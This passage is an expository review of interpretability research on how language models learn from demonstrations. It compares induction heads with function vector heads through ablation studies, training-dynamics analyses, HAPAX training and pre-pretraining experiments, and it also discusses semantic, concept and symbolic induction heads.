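Neither Crosbie and Shutova nor Sabry and Belz checked whether the heads they removed were also function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt did, in 12 models with between 48 and 1,200 heads each: seven from the open Pythia family, four sizes of GPT-2, and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. They scored each head for induction and for its effect on few-shot answers (the function vector score), which they measured with the patching test of Todd and colleagues. They counted the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and function vector heads, respectively.

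The two groups are largely separate. In seven of the 12 models they had no head in common, and in the other five they shared 5 to 15%. Function vector heads also tend to lie in slightly deeper layers. But the scores are related. A typical function vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile of all heads on induction, and the reverse is also true. (Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training.)

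This correlation matters when researchers remove many heads. In a model with 1,000 heads, there are 20 function vector heads. If most of them rank among the top 100 on induction, removing those 100 also removes most of the function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt's results are consistent with this overlap. In their first round of mean ablations, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads but less than removing function vector heads. As they removed more heads, up to 20% of the model, the damage from removing induction heads and function vector heads converged.

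They therefore introduced ablation with exclusion. Imagine all the heads of a model inside a box, with one circle around the top 2% by induction score and another around the top 2% by function vector score. The circles may overlap, and the heads in the overlap belong to both groups. To test induction heads, the experimenter leaves the whole function vector circle alone, including the overlap, and removes the $n$ heads with the highest induction scores outside it:

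$$\text{removed} = \text{top } n \text{ by induction score among heads not in } F$$

where $F$ is the set of function vector heads. To test function vector heads, the roles are reversed.

Suppose the model with 1,000 heads has 20 induction heads and 20 function vector heads, with three heads in both groups. Without exclusion, the 20 induction heads removed include the three shared heads, so if accuracy falls, the loss of those three may be the cause. With exclusion, the experimenter removes the other 17 induction heads, keeps the three shared heads, and removes the next three heads in the induction ranking that are not among the 20 function vector heads. The total removed is still 20, so the comparison with random heads remains fair.

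The second round of ablations led to a different conclusion. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads that were not induction heads still reduced it severely, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. The effects were similar only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters. The results also held when Yin and Steinhardt replaced a head's output with that of another, randomly chosen head. They conclude that function vector heads drive few-shot learning, and that earlier studies had attributed to induction heads the effects of heads that were both types.

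Function vector scores show no clear trend with model size, and Llama 2, one of the two largest models, has particularly low ones. Higher scores alone therefore can't explain why removing these heads does more harm in larger models, and the researchers don't have a full explanation.

### Why the token-loss difference gives the opposite answer

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the exclusive ablations, this time measuring the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts. In models of up to 160 million parameters, removing either group of heads had little more effect than removing random ones. In models of 345 million parameters or more, the ranking reversed, and removing induction heads changed the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads, though the gap narrowed in larger models.

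On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, Yin and Steinhardt therefore agree with them, at least about which of the two groups matters more. They disagree with extending this conclusion from the token-loss difference to learning from demonstrations. They attribute the apparent conflict with earlier work mainly to the choice of measure, but also to the overlap between the groups and the use of small models, where the two kinds of head differ less in importance.

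Crosbie and Shutova also counted correct few-shot answers, in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, so the choice of measure cannot explain why their results conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's. The overlap between the two groups of heads might explain it, but the tasks also differed. Yin and Steinhardt classify 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive, while in Crosbie and Shutova's tasks the label can always be copied from the prompt. Induction heads could matter a great deal when the label can be copied and little in abstractive tasks, even if no head belonged to both groups.

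Function vector heads may still help predict ordinary text even if removing them barely changes the token-loss difference, because this measure only captures effects that differ between early and late tokens. If removing a group of heads raises the loss by 0.2 at both the 50th and the 500th token, the model predicts worse at both positions, but the difference between the two losses stays the same.

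### Does the comparison favour function vector heads?

Function vector heads are selected for improving few-shot answers, and induction heads for where they attend in a string of random tokens, so we should expect the first group to matter more for few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt avoid the most obvious form of this bias by scoring heads on one set of tasks and testing them on another. Of the 37 tasks they took from the original function vector study, they randomly chose 26 to score the heads and kept 11 for the evaluation. They also added eight new evaluation tasks, four of them variants of existing tasks and four "binding" tasks, which test whether a model can keep track of which attribute belongs to which thing.

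The split does not make the selection even-handed, however, and each group of heads came out ahead on the measure most similar to the test used to select it. The scoring and evaluation prompts both contain ten demonstrations and mostly ask for short answers to short inputs, so a head that restores answers on 26 such tasks is likely to matter on 19 more. The token-loss difference has the opposite bias, because induction heads are selected for handling repeated tokens and a model scores better on this measure by predicting text that repeats itself. A fairer comparison would select both groups by their effect on few-shot answers, or both by some behaviour measured on unrelated text.

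But the bias can only explain why function vector heads do better than induction heads, not the more informative finding that removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones. If these tasks depended on matching and copying, losing the heads that do it best should have hurt performance, however the researchers chose the function vector heads.

A different objection to that half is that exclusion may spare the induction heads that matter most. The overlap figures limit how many heads this could affect. In the seven models where the groups share no heads, exclusion makes little or no difference until the experimenter removes more than 2% of the model's heads, because none of the top induction heads is excluded. In the other five, exclusion protects 5 to 15% of the top induction heads. In a model with 1,024 heads and about 20 induction heads, that would be one to three heads.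 Removing ten heads from Llama has large effects, which suggests that three can matter, so the objection has some force in those five models.

Excluding the shared heads also doesn't settle what they do. A head that scores high on both tests might help by copying a label from a similar demonstration or by writing a summary of the task, and removing it eliminates both contributions at once. Yin and Steinhardt show that function vector heads remain important when the shared heads are excluded. This is good evidence that function vector heads matter, but it doesn't show that the shared heads' induction behaviour is irrelevant.

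Ablating a group of heads can also hide large effects that cancel out. In three Pythia models, Wang separated task-sensitive heads that support the right answer from those that suppress it, and removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. On one task in the 410-million-parameter model, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability advantage of the right answer by 0.25, removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both changed almost nothing. Other heads may also compensate for the missing ones, which would lower the apparent importance of any group.

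### Models that reuse their layers

In October 2026, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeated the exclusive ablations in models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters, some of them depth-grown or looped. An ordinary model trains all its layers from the start. A depth-grown model starts with four layers, and during training the researchers repeatedly duplicate four layers from the middle, which then develop separately from the originals. A looped model runs the text through some of its layers more than once. The main comparison at 3 billion parameters used an ordinary model with 36 layers, a model grown to the same depth, and a looped model with 28 layers, eight of which run twice. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

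The researchers scored function vector heads on 29 tasks and tested few-shot performance on 19 others, measuring how much the words in each answer overlapped with those in the correct one. They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads. In all three models, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads caused the larger reduction in the token-loss difference. Both of Yin and Steinhardt's main findings therefore hold in these newer models, which have different training data.

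However, the balance between the two groups depends on how the model was built. When the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more than the ordinary one on both measures. In the grown model, this probably has to do with how its layers were copied. Its 12 strongest induction heads descend from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of them come from the same two. Those two already had high induction scores before the first duplication, so each round of growth made more copies of a mechanism the small network had learned early. The grown and looped models also gained more from context than the ordinary model. With eight worked examples of school mathematics problems in the prompt, the grown model was about seven points more accurate.

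The study also shows why the two measures disagree. With 9% of the heads removed, the researchers recorded how much the loss rose at each position in a text of 4,096 tokens. Apart from the first few tokens, removing function vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads early in the text, and this harm then stayed roughly level. The harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position:

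| | Early in the text | Later in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector heads removed | larger rise in loss | about the same rise |
| Induction heads removed | smaller rise in loss | steadily growing rise |

The token-loss difference subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so it captures damage that grows through the text but largely cancels damage that stays constant. In the ordinary model, removing function vector heads changed this difference less than removing induction heads did, but function vector heads were still more important for predicting tokens, even at the end of the text. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important.

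The few-shot half of this replication has a limitation that again favours function vector heads. The researchers replaced the heads' outputs only at the last token of the prompt and at the generated tokens. Function vector heads are identified by their output at the last token, so the ablation removes the output that defines them. It leaves intact any contribution an induction head makes earlier, while the model is processing the demonstrations. The choice of tasks also favours function vector heads, since only three of the 19 are extractive by Yin and Steinhardt's classification. The researchers also trained each model only once, so differences between the grown, looped and ordinary models could partly reflect chance.

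### A few-shot task that consists of copying

If induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy because most of the tasks are abstractive, they should matter a lot when the task is to copy. Bajaj and colleagues tested this alongside their experiment with 500 random words. Their prompts contained lists of 14 letters in random order, with each list followed by an exact copy, and the model had to reproduce the last list. The table gives the probability that the model, after recalling one letter, produced the correct next one.

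| Model | No heads removed | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The contrast between targeted and random ablation is clearest in the instruction-tuned models. It is weak in the base Llama model, where removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 targeted ones. With 100 heads removed, recall was usually poor regardless of which heads were removed. Mistral and Gemma never learned the task reliably, so the result covers only two model families.

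Bajaj and colleagues did not exclude function vector heads, so some of the 50 heads may have been both induction heads and function vector heads. But a summary of the task could hardly be enough here, because it might tell the model to repeat the list, while the order of the 14 random letters has to come from the list itself. The score also measures few-shot performance rather than a difference in token loss. The heads that few-shot accuracy depends on therefore vary with the task, and induction heads matter a great deal for copying a list in order.

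## Must induction heads form before in-context learning can develop?

Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that stage of training. It doesn't show that the model had to form induction heads before it could learn from demonstrations. A model might make little use of its induction heads by the end of training even though its more useful heads developed from them. Another model might depend heavily on its induction heads, but could have learned to do the same tasks another way if they had never formed. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to follow models through training or change the training itself.

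### The order of events in Pythia

Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training, using eight saved checkpoints of each. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, or after roughly 2 billion tokens. Their scores rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly. Function vector scores started to rise only at about step 16,000, after roughly 33 billion tokens, and kept rising slowly until training ended.

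Many of the heads that ended up with high function vector scores had been induction heads first. Early in training, their induction scores were as high as those of the heads that remained induction heads, then fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. The timing makes this less surprising, because induction scores had stopped rising by the time function vector scores began to rise sharply, which left little opportunity for the reverse change.

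Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function vector scores rose, so induction heads may have produced the first gains. But copying labels can also raise accuracy on tasks classed as abstractive, and eight checkpoints give only a rough order of events.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. On this view, learning the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more effective one, which gradually replaces it. This would explain why some induction heads become function vector heads but not the reverse, and why removing pure induction heads from a trained model reduces few-shot accuracy so little. It doesn't explain the function vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

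The second conjecture is that function vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. On this view, a head continues to perform induction, but its induction score falls because its attention comes to serve other purposes too. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function vector heads without significant induction scores still greatly harms in-context learning, which is hard to explain if in-context learning depends on the combination. But their ablation spared only the strongest induction heads, and most function vector heads score fairly high on induction, so many of the heads they removed may still have done some induction.

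They favour the first conjecture but call it speculation. They suggest testing it by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function vector heads still develop.

### What makes induction heads form

Such a test requires some control over whether induction heads form, and much of it comes from the training data. Aoyama and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Chan and others trained models to classify images from a few labelled examples. Three properties of the data made the models rely more on the examples and less on what they had stored in their weights: similar items came in bursts, items within a class varied, and an item's class could change. Only a skewed distribution, with a few very common classes and many rare ones, led models to use both the examples and their stored information well. Natural language is skewed in this way too, but the study examined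 image classification and the behaviour of whole models, so it is only indirect evidence about induction heads in language models.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* examines why induction heads appear so suddenly. Presumably neither a previous-token head nor an induction head reduces the loss much without the other. To study how the parts depend on each other, the researchers "clamped" some of them, holding their activity at chosen values while the rest of the network trained. They took the idea from optogenetics, which switches particular nerve cells on and off. They identified three subcircuits whose interaction drives the formation of induction heads. In Muşat and colleagues' simplified model, however, the output part was somewhat useful from the start.

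Aoyama and colleagues have a formula that uses batch size and context length to predict when induction heads appear. They also studied whether the heads appear at all. In a small two-layer model, no induction heads formed within a billion tokens of training when the context was 16 tokens or fewer. When they kept the context length fixed and varied only the share of texts with repeated word pairs, more repetition made the induction scores rise faster but didn't significantly change when they started to rise.

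They then separated two aspects of repetition. The *frequency* $f$ is how often a token A returns after an earlier A was followed by B. The *reliability* $r$ is how often B then follows again:

$$f = P(A, B, \dots, A), \qquad r = P(B \mid A, B, \dots, A)$$

They trained 60 models on text generated from natural word-pair statistics, each with a different combination of the two. The boundary between models that formed induction heads and models that didn't was approximately

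$$r = 0.156\, f^{-0.378}$$

If 10% of tokens are returns of this kind, B must follow again about 37% of the time. If only 1% are, B must follow about 89% of the time. Reliability matters more than frequency. Heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not with a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. A copying rule that applies less often but is right more often when it does apply is evidently easier to learn.

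In fully artificial text, repetition was not enough to form induction heads when each token was otherwise independent of the one before it. No head reached a high induction score, even with the frequency and reliability of repetition both at 0.9. A skewed vocabulary mattered only near the boundary, where induction heads formed only if the text also had word categories and dependence between neighbouring tokens.

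Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads back to particular training texts. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training text counted slightly more. For a text $z$, a head with weights $\theta_h$, and a measure $f$ of how well the head does induction, the influence is

$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f$$

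where $L(z)$ is the loss on the text and $H$ describes how the loss curves around the current weights. The estimate covers only the head's own weights, so it misses any text that helps by improving the previous-token head.

The most influential texts were highly repetitive and included XML and LaTeX markup, database records, and nonsense strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". To check the estimates, Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when the heads form. Ignoring the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or repeating random texts had almost no effect.

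But no small set of texts is necessary. The altered models eventually reached similar induction scores, and in one test the scores kept rising even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts. Influential texts were spread evenly through training, with no cluster just before the heads appeared. These findings fit the results of Aoyama and colleagues, since repetition is a general property of the corpus. Filtering out a few documents will therefore not prevent a language model from forming induction heads.

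### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues found a way to remove most of the incentive. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, a linguist's term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but training ignores its predictions of tokens that an induction head could have copied. A position $j$ is ignored if its token and the one before it have already occurred together:

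$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

The loss is the average over the remaining positions $\mathcal{U}$:

$$L_{\text{HAPAX}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

In the sequence A B C A B C, the training loss leaves out the second B and the second C but includes the second A, because induction can't predict a single repeated token. The model still receives all six tokens as input and can use them to predict later ones.

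The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters and 128 heads each, one normally and one with HAPAX. Both used Pythia's settings and the same 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX ignored 31.7%. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 heads reached an induction score above 80% at some point in training, most of them in a sudden early rise. Only one head did in the HAPAX model, and its score rose gradually. Six of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest induction scores lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

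HAPAX reduced copying because of which tokens it ignored, not how many. Şahin and colleagues tested this by training a third model that ignored the same number of positions in each text, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, almost the same as the ordinary model's 93.7%, while the HAPAX model's accuracy was 13.3%.

Extractive tasks suffered, as one would expect. Accuracy at picking the first of three words fell from 94.9% to 19.1%. But average accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks, with five demonstrations each, hardly changed. The table gives it in percent, first with ordinary prompts and then with the target kept out, meaning that no demonstration had the same answer as the query:

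| Type of task | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, target kept out | HAPAX, target kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
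| **All 34** | **20.6** | **19.5** | **15.1** | **22.1** |

When the target was kept out, the HAPAX model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two models differed significantly. Accuracy on abstractive tasks began to rise at about the same time in both models. Learning these tasks therefore did not require the surge of induction heads.

The HAPAX model's seven-point lead when the target is kept out of the demonstrations needs more caution, because this setting can mislead a model that copies. If a task has only two labels, every demonstration must carry the one that is wrong for the query. An ordinary model given five "negative" examples is likely to output "negative" again, and its accuracy on sentiment fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. Tasks with so many possible answers that keeping the target out makes no difference allow a fairer comparison. On two such kinds of task, word forms and translation,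 the HAPAX model still scored higher, for example 78.2% against 55.3% on turning verbs into the past tense. One possible reason is that HAPAX averages the loss over fewer tokens, so each remaining token counts about 1.46 times as much, which gives more weight in training to predictions that copying can't solve.

Function vector heads still developed under HAPAX, and removing them hurt abstractive tasks more than removing heads with high induction scores. This is close to the test that Yin and Steinhardt proposed, and it counts against the strong form of their first conjecture, that function vector heads can only develop from induction heads. A weaker form may well hold, in which some induction heads turn into function vector heads during ordinary training because they already attend to useful positions, even though the model could have developed the same function another way.

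The two models seem to work differently inside. Removing just two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model's accuracy declined more gradually as more heads were removed. So an ordinary model can depend on part of the induction circuit for a skill that another model learns with much less of that circuit.

### How much induction was left?

HAPAX reduced induction without eliminating it. If the ordinary model's copying accuracy stayed near 94%, a 66% drop leaves the HAPAX model at roughly 30%, up from 13% at step 5,000. Some of the matching may arise with almost no dedicated training. Previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word. When Şahin and colleagues fed the output of a layer with such heads into a network with random weights, the highest induction score in later layers rose from 0.076 to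 0.122 without any training. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest induction heads in the fully trained ordinary model. A few weak induction heads might therefore have been enough to support abstractive learning, and the HAPAX results don't rule this out.

More direct attempts to suppress the heads failed because training still rewarded copying. When the researchers penalised the induction attention pattern during training, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. When they reset the weights of any head whose induction score passed 0.3, a model with 160 million parameters ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual.

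HAPAX also ignores only exact repeats. The tokens for "National" with and without a leading space are different but have similar vectors, so one can still help predict the other. A stricter version therefore also ignored repeats of similar tokens, 52.5% of the total. Copying fell by 89%, but average abstractive accuracy fell too, to 10.9% on ordinary prompts and 12.8% with the target kept out. Şahin and colleagues attribute this to the loss of useful training signal unrelated to copying. That is plausible, since the method treats many merely related tokens as repeats. Results varied by task. Accuracy on capitals was 29.1%, about the same as the ordinary model's 29.6%, and accuracy on antonyms rose from 0.7% to 7.3%. Still, average accuracy was worse in this version, where induction was weakest, and the experiment can't show whether the cause was weaker induction or the lost training signal.

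Accuracy was low throughout, and a model that gets 2% of antonyms right is weak evidence of how capable models learn them. Training also stopped at step 19,900, soon after the step at which function vector scores began to rise in Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia models, so the study covers only the beginning of that development.

The main comparison rests on one random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Two further seeds, run on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, gave the same overall result. Eight and nine heads passed 80% in the ordinary models, compared with one and two in the HAPAX models. In both pairs, abstractive accuracy with the target kept out stayed below 3% until step 3,000, then rose in the ordinary and HAPAX models together. Even in the ordinary models, therefore, abstractive skill came well after the surge of induction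 heads. A larger pair with 2.8 billion parameters also gave similar results. The HAPAX model scored 25.2% on ordinary prompts and 30.3% with the target kept out, compared with 23.0% and 18.4% for the ordinary model.

### Two opposite conclusions from two measures

Chen and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. When they repeated influential texts, induction scores and in-context learning rose together, and when they ignored those texts, both were worse. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning.

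But Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the average loss over the first 50, which is similar to the token-loss difference. They didn't test whether the models got better at answering from demonstrations. Their intervention also affects more than the heads, because extra XML and LaTeX can teach every part of a model to exploit repetition. They accept that hidden common causes remain possible.

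The two kinds of measure can give very different results for models trained with HAPAX. In the two extra runs, the ordinary models' token-loss difference rose to 0.45 at step 1,600 and settled at about 0.42. The HAPAX models' difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning that they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. By this measure the HAPAX models had learned nothing from context, but their abstractive accuracy was as good as that of the ordinary models.

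Şahin and colleagues therefore propose a revised measure that uses only texts where neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied from an earlier match. On these texts, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. So the phase change in the original measure appears to be mostly the model learning to copy. Both groups can be right about their own experiments, because Chen and colleagues measured how well models predict later text, while Şahin and colleagues also tested how well models answer from demonstrations.

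### Giving a model induction heads early

If induction heads were a bottleneck, helping a model to form them should also help it learn from demonstrations. Sabry and Belz tested this by inserting strings of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, into ordinary training text. At first a string preceded half of the texts, and this share fell steadily to zero during training. For other models, they reversed the copy or mixed exact and reversed copies. Models of the same size received the same amount of computation, so the strings replaced some natural text.

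Training with the strings brought little clear benefit. Average scores on 14 standard few-shot benchmarks were almost the same with and without them. At one billion parameters, for instance, the best model trained with strings scored 24.3, and the one trained only on natural text scored 24.2. On 19 simpler tasks, such as changing capital letters or choosing a word from a list, the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text clearly did best.

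Sabry and Belz say that the strings reliably increased induction activity, but their measurements support this only for the smaller models, where the heads also appeared in earlier layers. At one billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had the highest induction scores and more heads with a positive score (12 versus 6). The strings didn't produce stronger induction heads at that size, so the experiment doesn't show that stronger heads fail to help.

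They also conclude that models trained on natural text depend more on their induction heads, because removing these heads hurt them most. The table gives the percentage change in the average score on the 19 tasks:

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With copied strings: induction heads removed | With copied strings: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
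| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

The gap between the two kinds of removal is the fairer measure, and at half a billion parameters it is larger in the model trained with strings (14.1 points) than in the one trained without (10.4). The smallest model's results also appear very noisy, since removing random heads produced a 17% improvement. The conclusion is therefore less secure than the finding that the strings, which gave extra practice at copying, brought no consistent gain in few-shot performance. That finding agrees with the HAPAX result that taking away practice at copying did not reduce abstractive skill.

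Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, gave models a finished induction circuit before their main training. They studied pre-pretraining, a short first phase of training on separate, often artificial text. Between this phase and the main training, they replaced the tokenizer, the token vectors and the output matrix, so that only structure inside the network could carry over. Their models had 127 million parameters. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is lower when predictions are better.

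After 10 million words of main training on English, models that had first trained on other English text had a perplexity up to 45% lower than models that started from random weights. Training first on German or Turkish gave most of that benefit, at 35% and 37%. To find the source, the researchers copied only the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads from a trained model into one with random weights. After 30 million words, this recovered 79% of the full benefit, compared with 37% for the first layer and six random heads. Resetting the same parts in the trained model left only 6% of its advantage.

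The researchers also wrote the circuit into a new model by hand, using measurements from the trained model but none of its weights. Before any training, the new model's four induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81. After training on 30 million words, its perplexity was 70.5, compared with 70.9 with full pre-pretraining and 88.4 from a random start. An early induction circuit therefore greatly improves text prediction when training data is scarce.

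The advantage shrank as the randomly initialised models formed their own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words, and had fallen to about 1% after 300 million words. By then, the models first trained on an artificial language of nested and crossing brackets were slightly better, although that training had given them no induction heads. In this setting, having the heads early sped up learning but gave no lasting advantage. Every model eventually formed them, so the experiment tests only the effect of their timing. Fittschen and colleagues also measured only perplexity, which leaves open whether a model that starts with induction heads develops function vector heads sooner.

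## Do some heads match meanings and rules as well as repeated words?

The induction heads in these experiments match and copy exact tokens. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that some induction heads also match by meaning, but their examples were hand-picked and came from one model. Later researchers devised tests for such heads and named them semantic, concept or symbolic induction heads, depending on what they retrieve. Others classified heads by role, separating those that identify the possible answers from those that choose among them. Because each study selects heads with its own test, the same head can have several names in the literature.

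### Heads that retrieve related words

An ordinary induction head raises the logit of the token it attends to. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that attend to one word and raise the logit of a related word from earlier in the text. Such a head might attend to "pen" and raise the logit of "nice", which described the pen, or "writing", which is what the pen is for.

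Their test starts from a sentence that contains a known related pair. Whenever a head attends mainly to one word of the pair, the researchers compute the probability that its OV circuit alone would give to each earlier token. They subtract the average from each probability and set negative results to zero, which leaves a boost $q_k$ for each token $k$. The relation index is the share of the total boost that goes to the related word $o$:

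$$a = \frac{q_o}{\sum_k q_k}$$

If a head boosts "nice" by 0.03 and all other earlier tokens by 0.07 together, its index for "nice" is 0.3. In InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, the best heads had an index close to 0.3 for verbs and their subjects or objects. When the researchers replaced the related word with the tenth token of the text, the index stayed below 0.1. But grammatically related words are usually close together, so this baseline doesn't rule out heads that boost any neighbour of the attended word. The definition also doesn't require a head to find an earlier match for the current token, so "induction" is a loose description.

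To connect these heads with in-context learning, Ren and colleagues trained another model and saved it every 200 steps. Almost from the start, the model predicted later tokens better than early ones. After about 400 steps (1.6 billion tokens) it began to answer few-shot prompts in the right format, such as a digit, and after 1,000 steps or more it began to give the correct answer. The relation index of some heads started to rise at this last stage, while for others it rose from the beginning. Ren and colleagues infer that semantic induction heads play a crucial role in in-context learning. They didn't remove any heads, however, so a shared cause could explain both the heads and the in-context learning, as with the phase change.

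### Heads that copy whole words

Copying token by token doesn't work well for translation, because a word and its translation can have different numbers of tokens. "Potatoes" may be two tokens ("pot" and "atoes") while its French equivalent is four. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) propose that models copy by two parallel routes. Token induction heads copy the next token, and concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word.

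To find concept induction heads, the researchers use words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains a string of random tokens, "waxwing", the same random string again, and finally "w". A corrupted version has different tokens in the first half, so there is nothing to copy. The researchers take a head's output just before the final "w" in the intact prompt, patch it into the corrupted one, and measure how much the probability of "ax" rises. A head that copies one token at a time would carry only "w" at that position, so if "ax" becomes more likely, the head has probably carried more of the word.

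To score token induction heads, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured each head's effect on the first of them. This score was uncorrelated with the concept induction score across heads in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Heads also had little effect on the second token of a random string, at most a third of the largest effect for real words. The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When the next word is "windowpane", token induction heads attend to its first token, "window", and concept induction heads attend to its last, "ane", where models tend to store information about the whole word.

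In the main experiment, the model read ten words and then had to continue a parallel list, such as their English translations. The results for Llama 2 7B were as follows:

| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translating words into English | still works | accuracy falls |
| Giving synonyms or antonyms | still works | accuracy falls |
| Copying random tokens | fails | still works |
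| Copying English words | still works | still works |

The model can still translate the French word for "potatoes" into English without its token induction heads, but it can't reproduce a meaningless string. If it loses its concept induction heads instead, it can reproduce the string but translates worse. It can still copy English words after losing either set of heads, because the other set can copy them too. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, but removing token induction heads from Pythia gave less clear results. The contrast between the two sets was also weaker for single-token words, which token induction heads may help translate.

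With 32 token induction heads removed, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest. Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line.

The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept induction heads while Llama 2 7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt that asked for a different word in Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese for "child". When they patched the outputs of function vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model kept the German prompt's word but gave it in English. In these prompts, concept induction heads determine which word the model translates, and function vector heads determine the output language.

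### Heads that continue an abstract pattern

Some patterns have no meaning to match. Suppose a prompt contains "cup rain cup" and "lamp goat lamp", and then "fork cloud". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "fork", but neither "fork" nor "cloud" appears in the examples. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied such patterns in Llama 3 70B, which completed 95% of them correctly after two examples. They propose that three kinds of head solve the task in turn:

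| Stage | Position | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | second "lamp" | first "lamp" | this item has the role A |
| Symbolic induction heads | end of the prompt | second "cup", second "lamp" | the next item has the role A |
| Retrieval heads | end of the prompt | "fork" | "fork" |

If the pattern were ABB, the abstraction heads would attend from the third item of each example to the second and write the role B. The symbolic induction heads would then predict B, and the retrieval heads would output "cloud".

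To find heads that carry roles, the researchers paired the ABA prompt with an ABB prompt made from the same words: "rain cup cup", "goat lamp lamp", "cloud fork". Each example ends with the same word in both prompts, and "fork" is the right answer to both. If a head carries only words, patching its output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should change nothing. If it carries the role B, the answer should move from "fork" to "cloud", which has that role in the ABA prompt. The score measures this shift, where $z$ is a logit before patching and $z^*$ the same logit afterwards:

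$$s = (z^*_{\text{cloud}} - z^*_{\text{fork}}) - (z_{\text{cloud}} - z_{\text{fork}})$$

Heads that score high at the ends of the examples are symbol abstraction heads, and those that score high at the end of the prompt are symbolic induction heads. For retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the query's two words.

Removing the top heads of any one stage quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost all of the model's heads were gone. The outputs of the first two stages still contain some information about the particular words, so the roles are not perfectly abstract.

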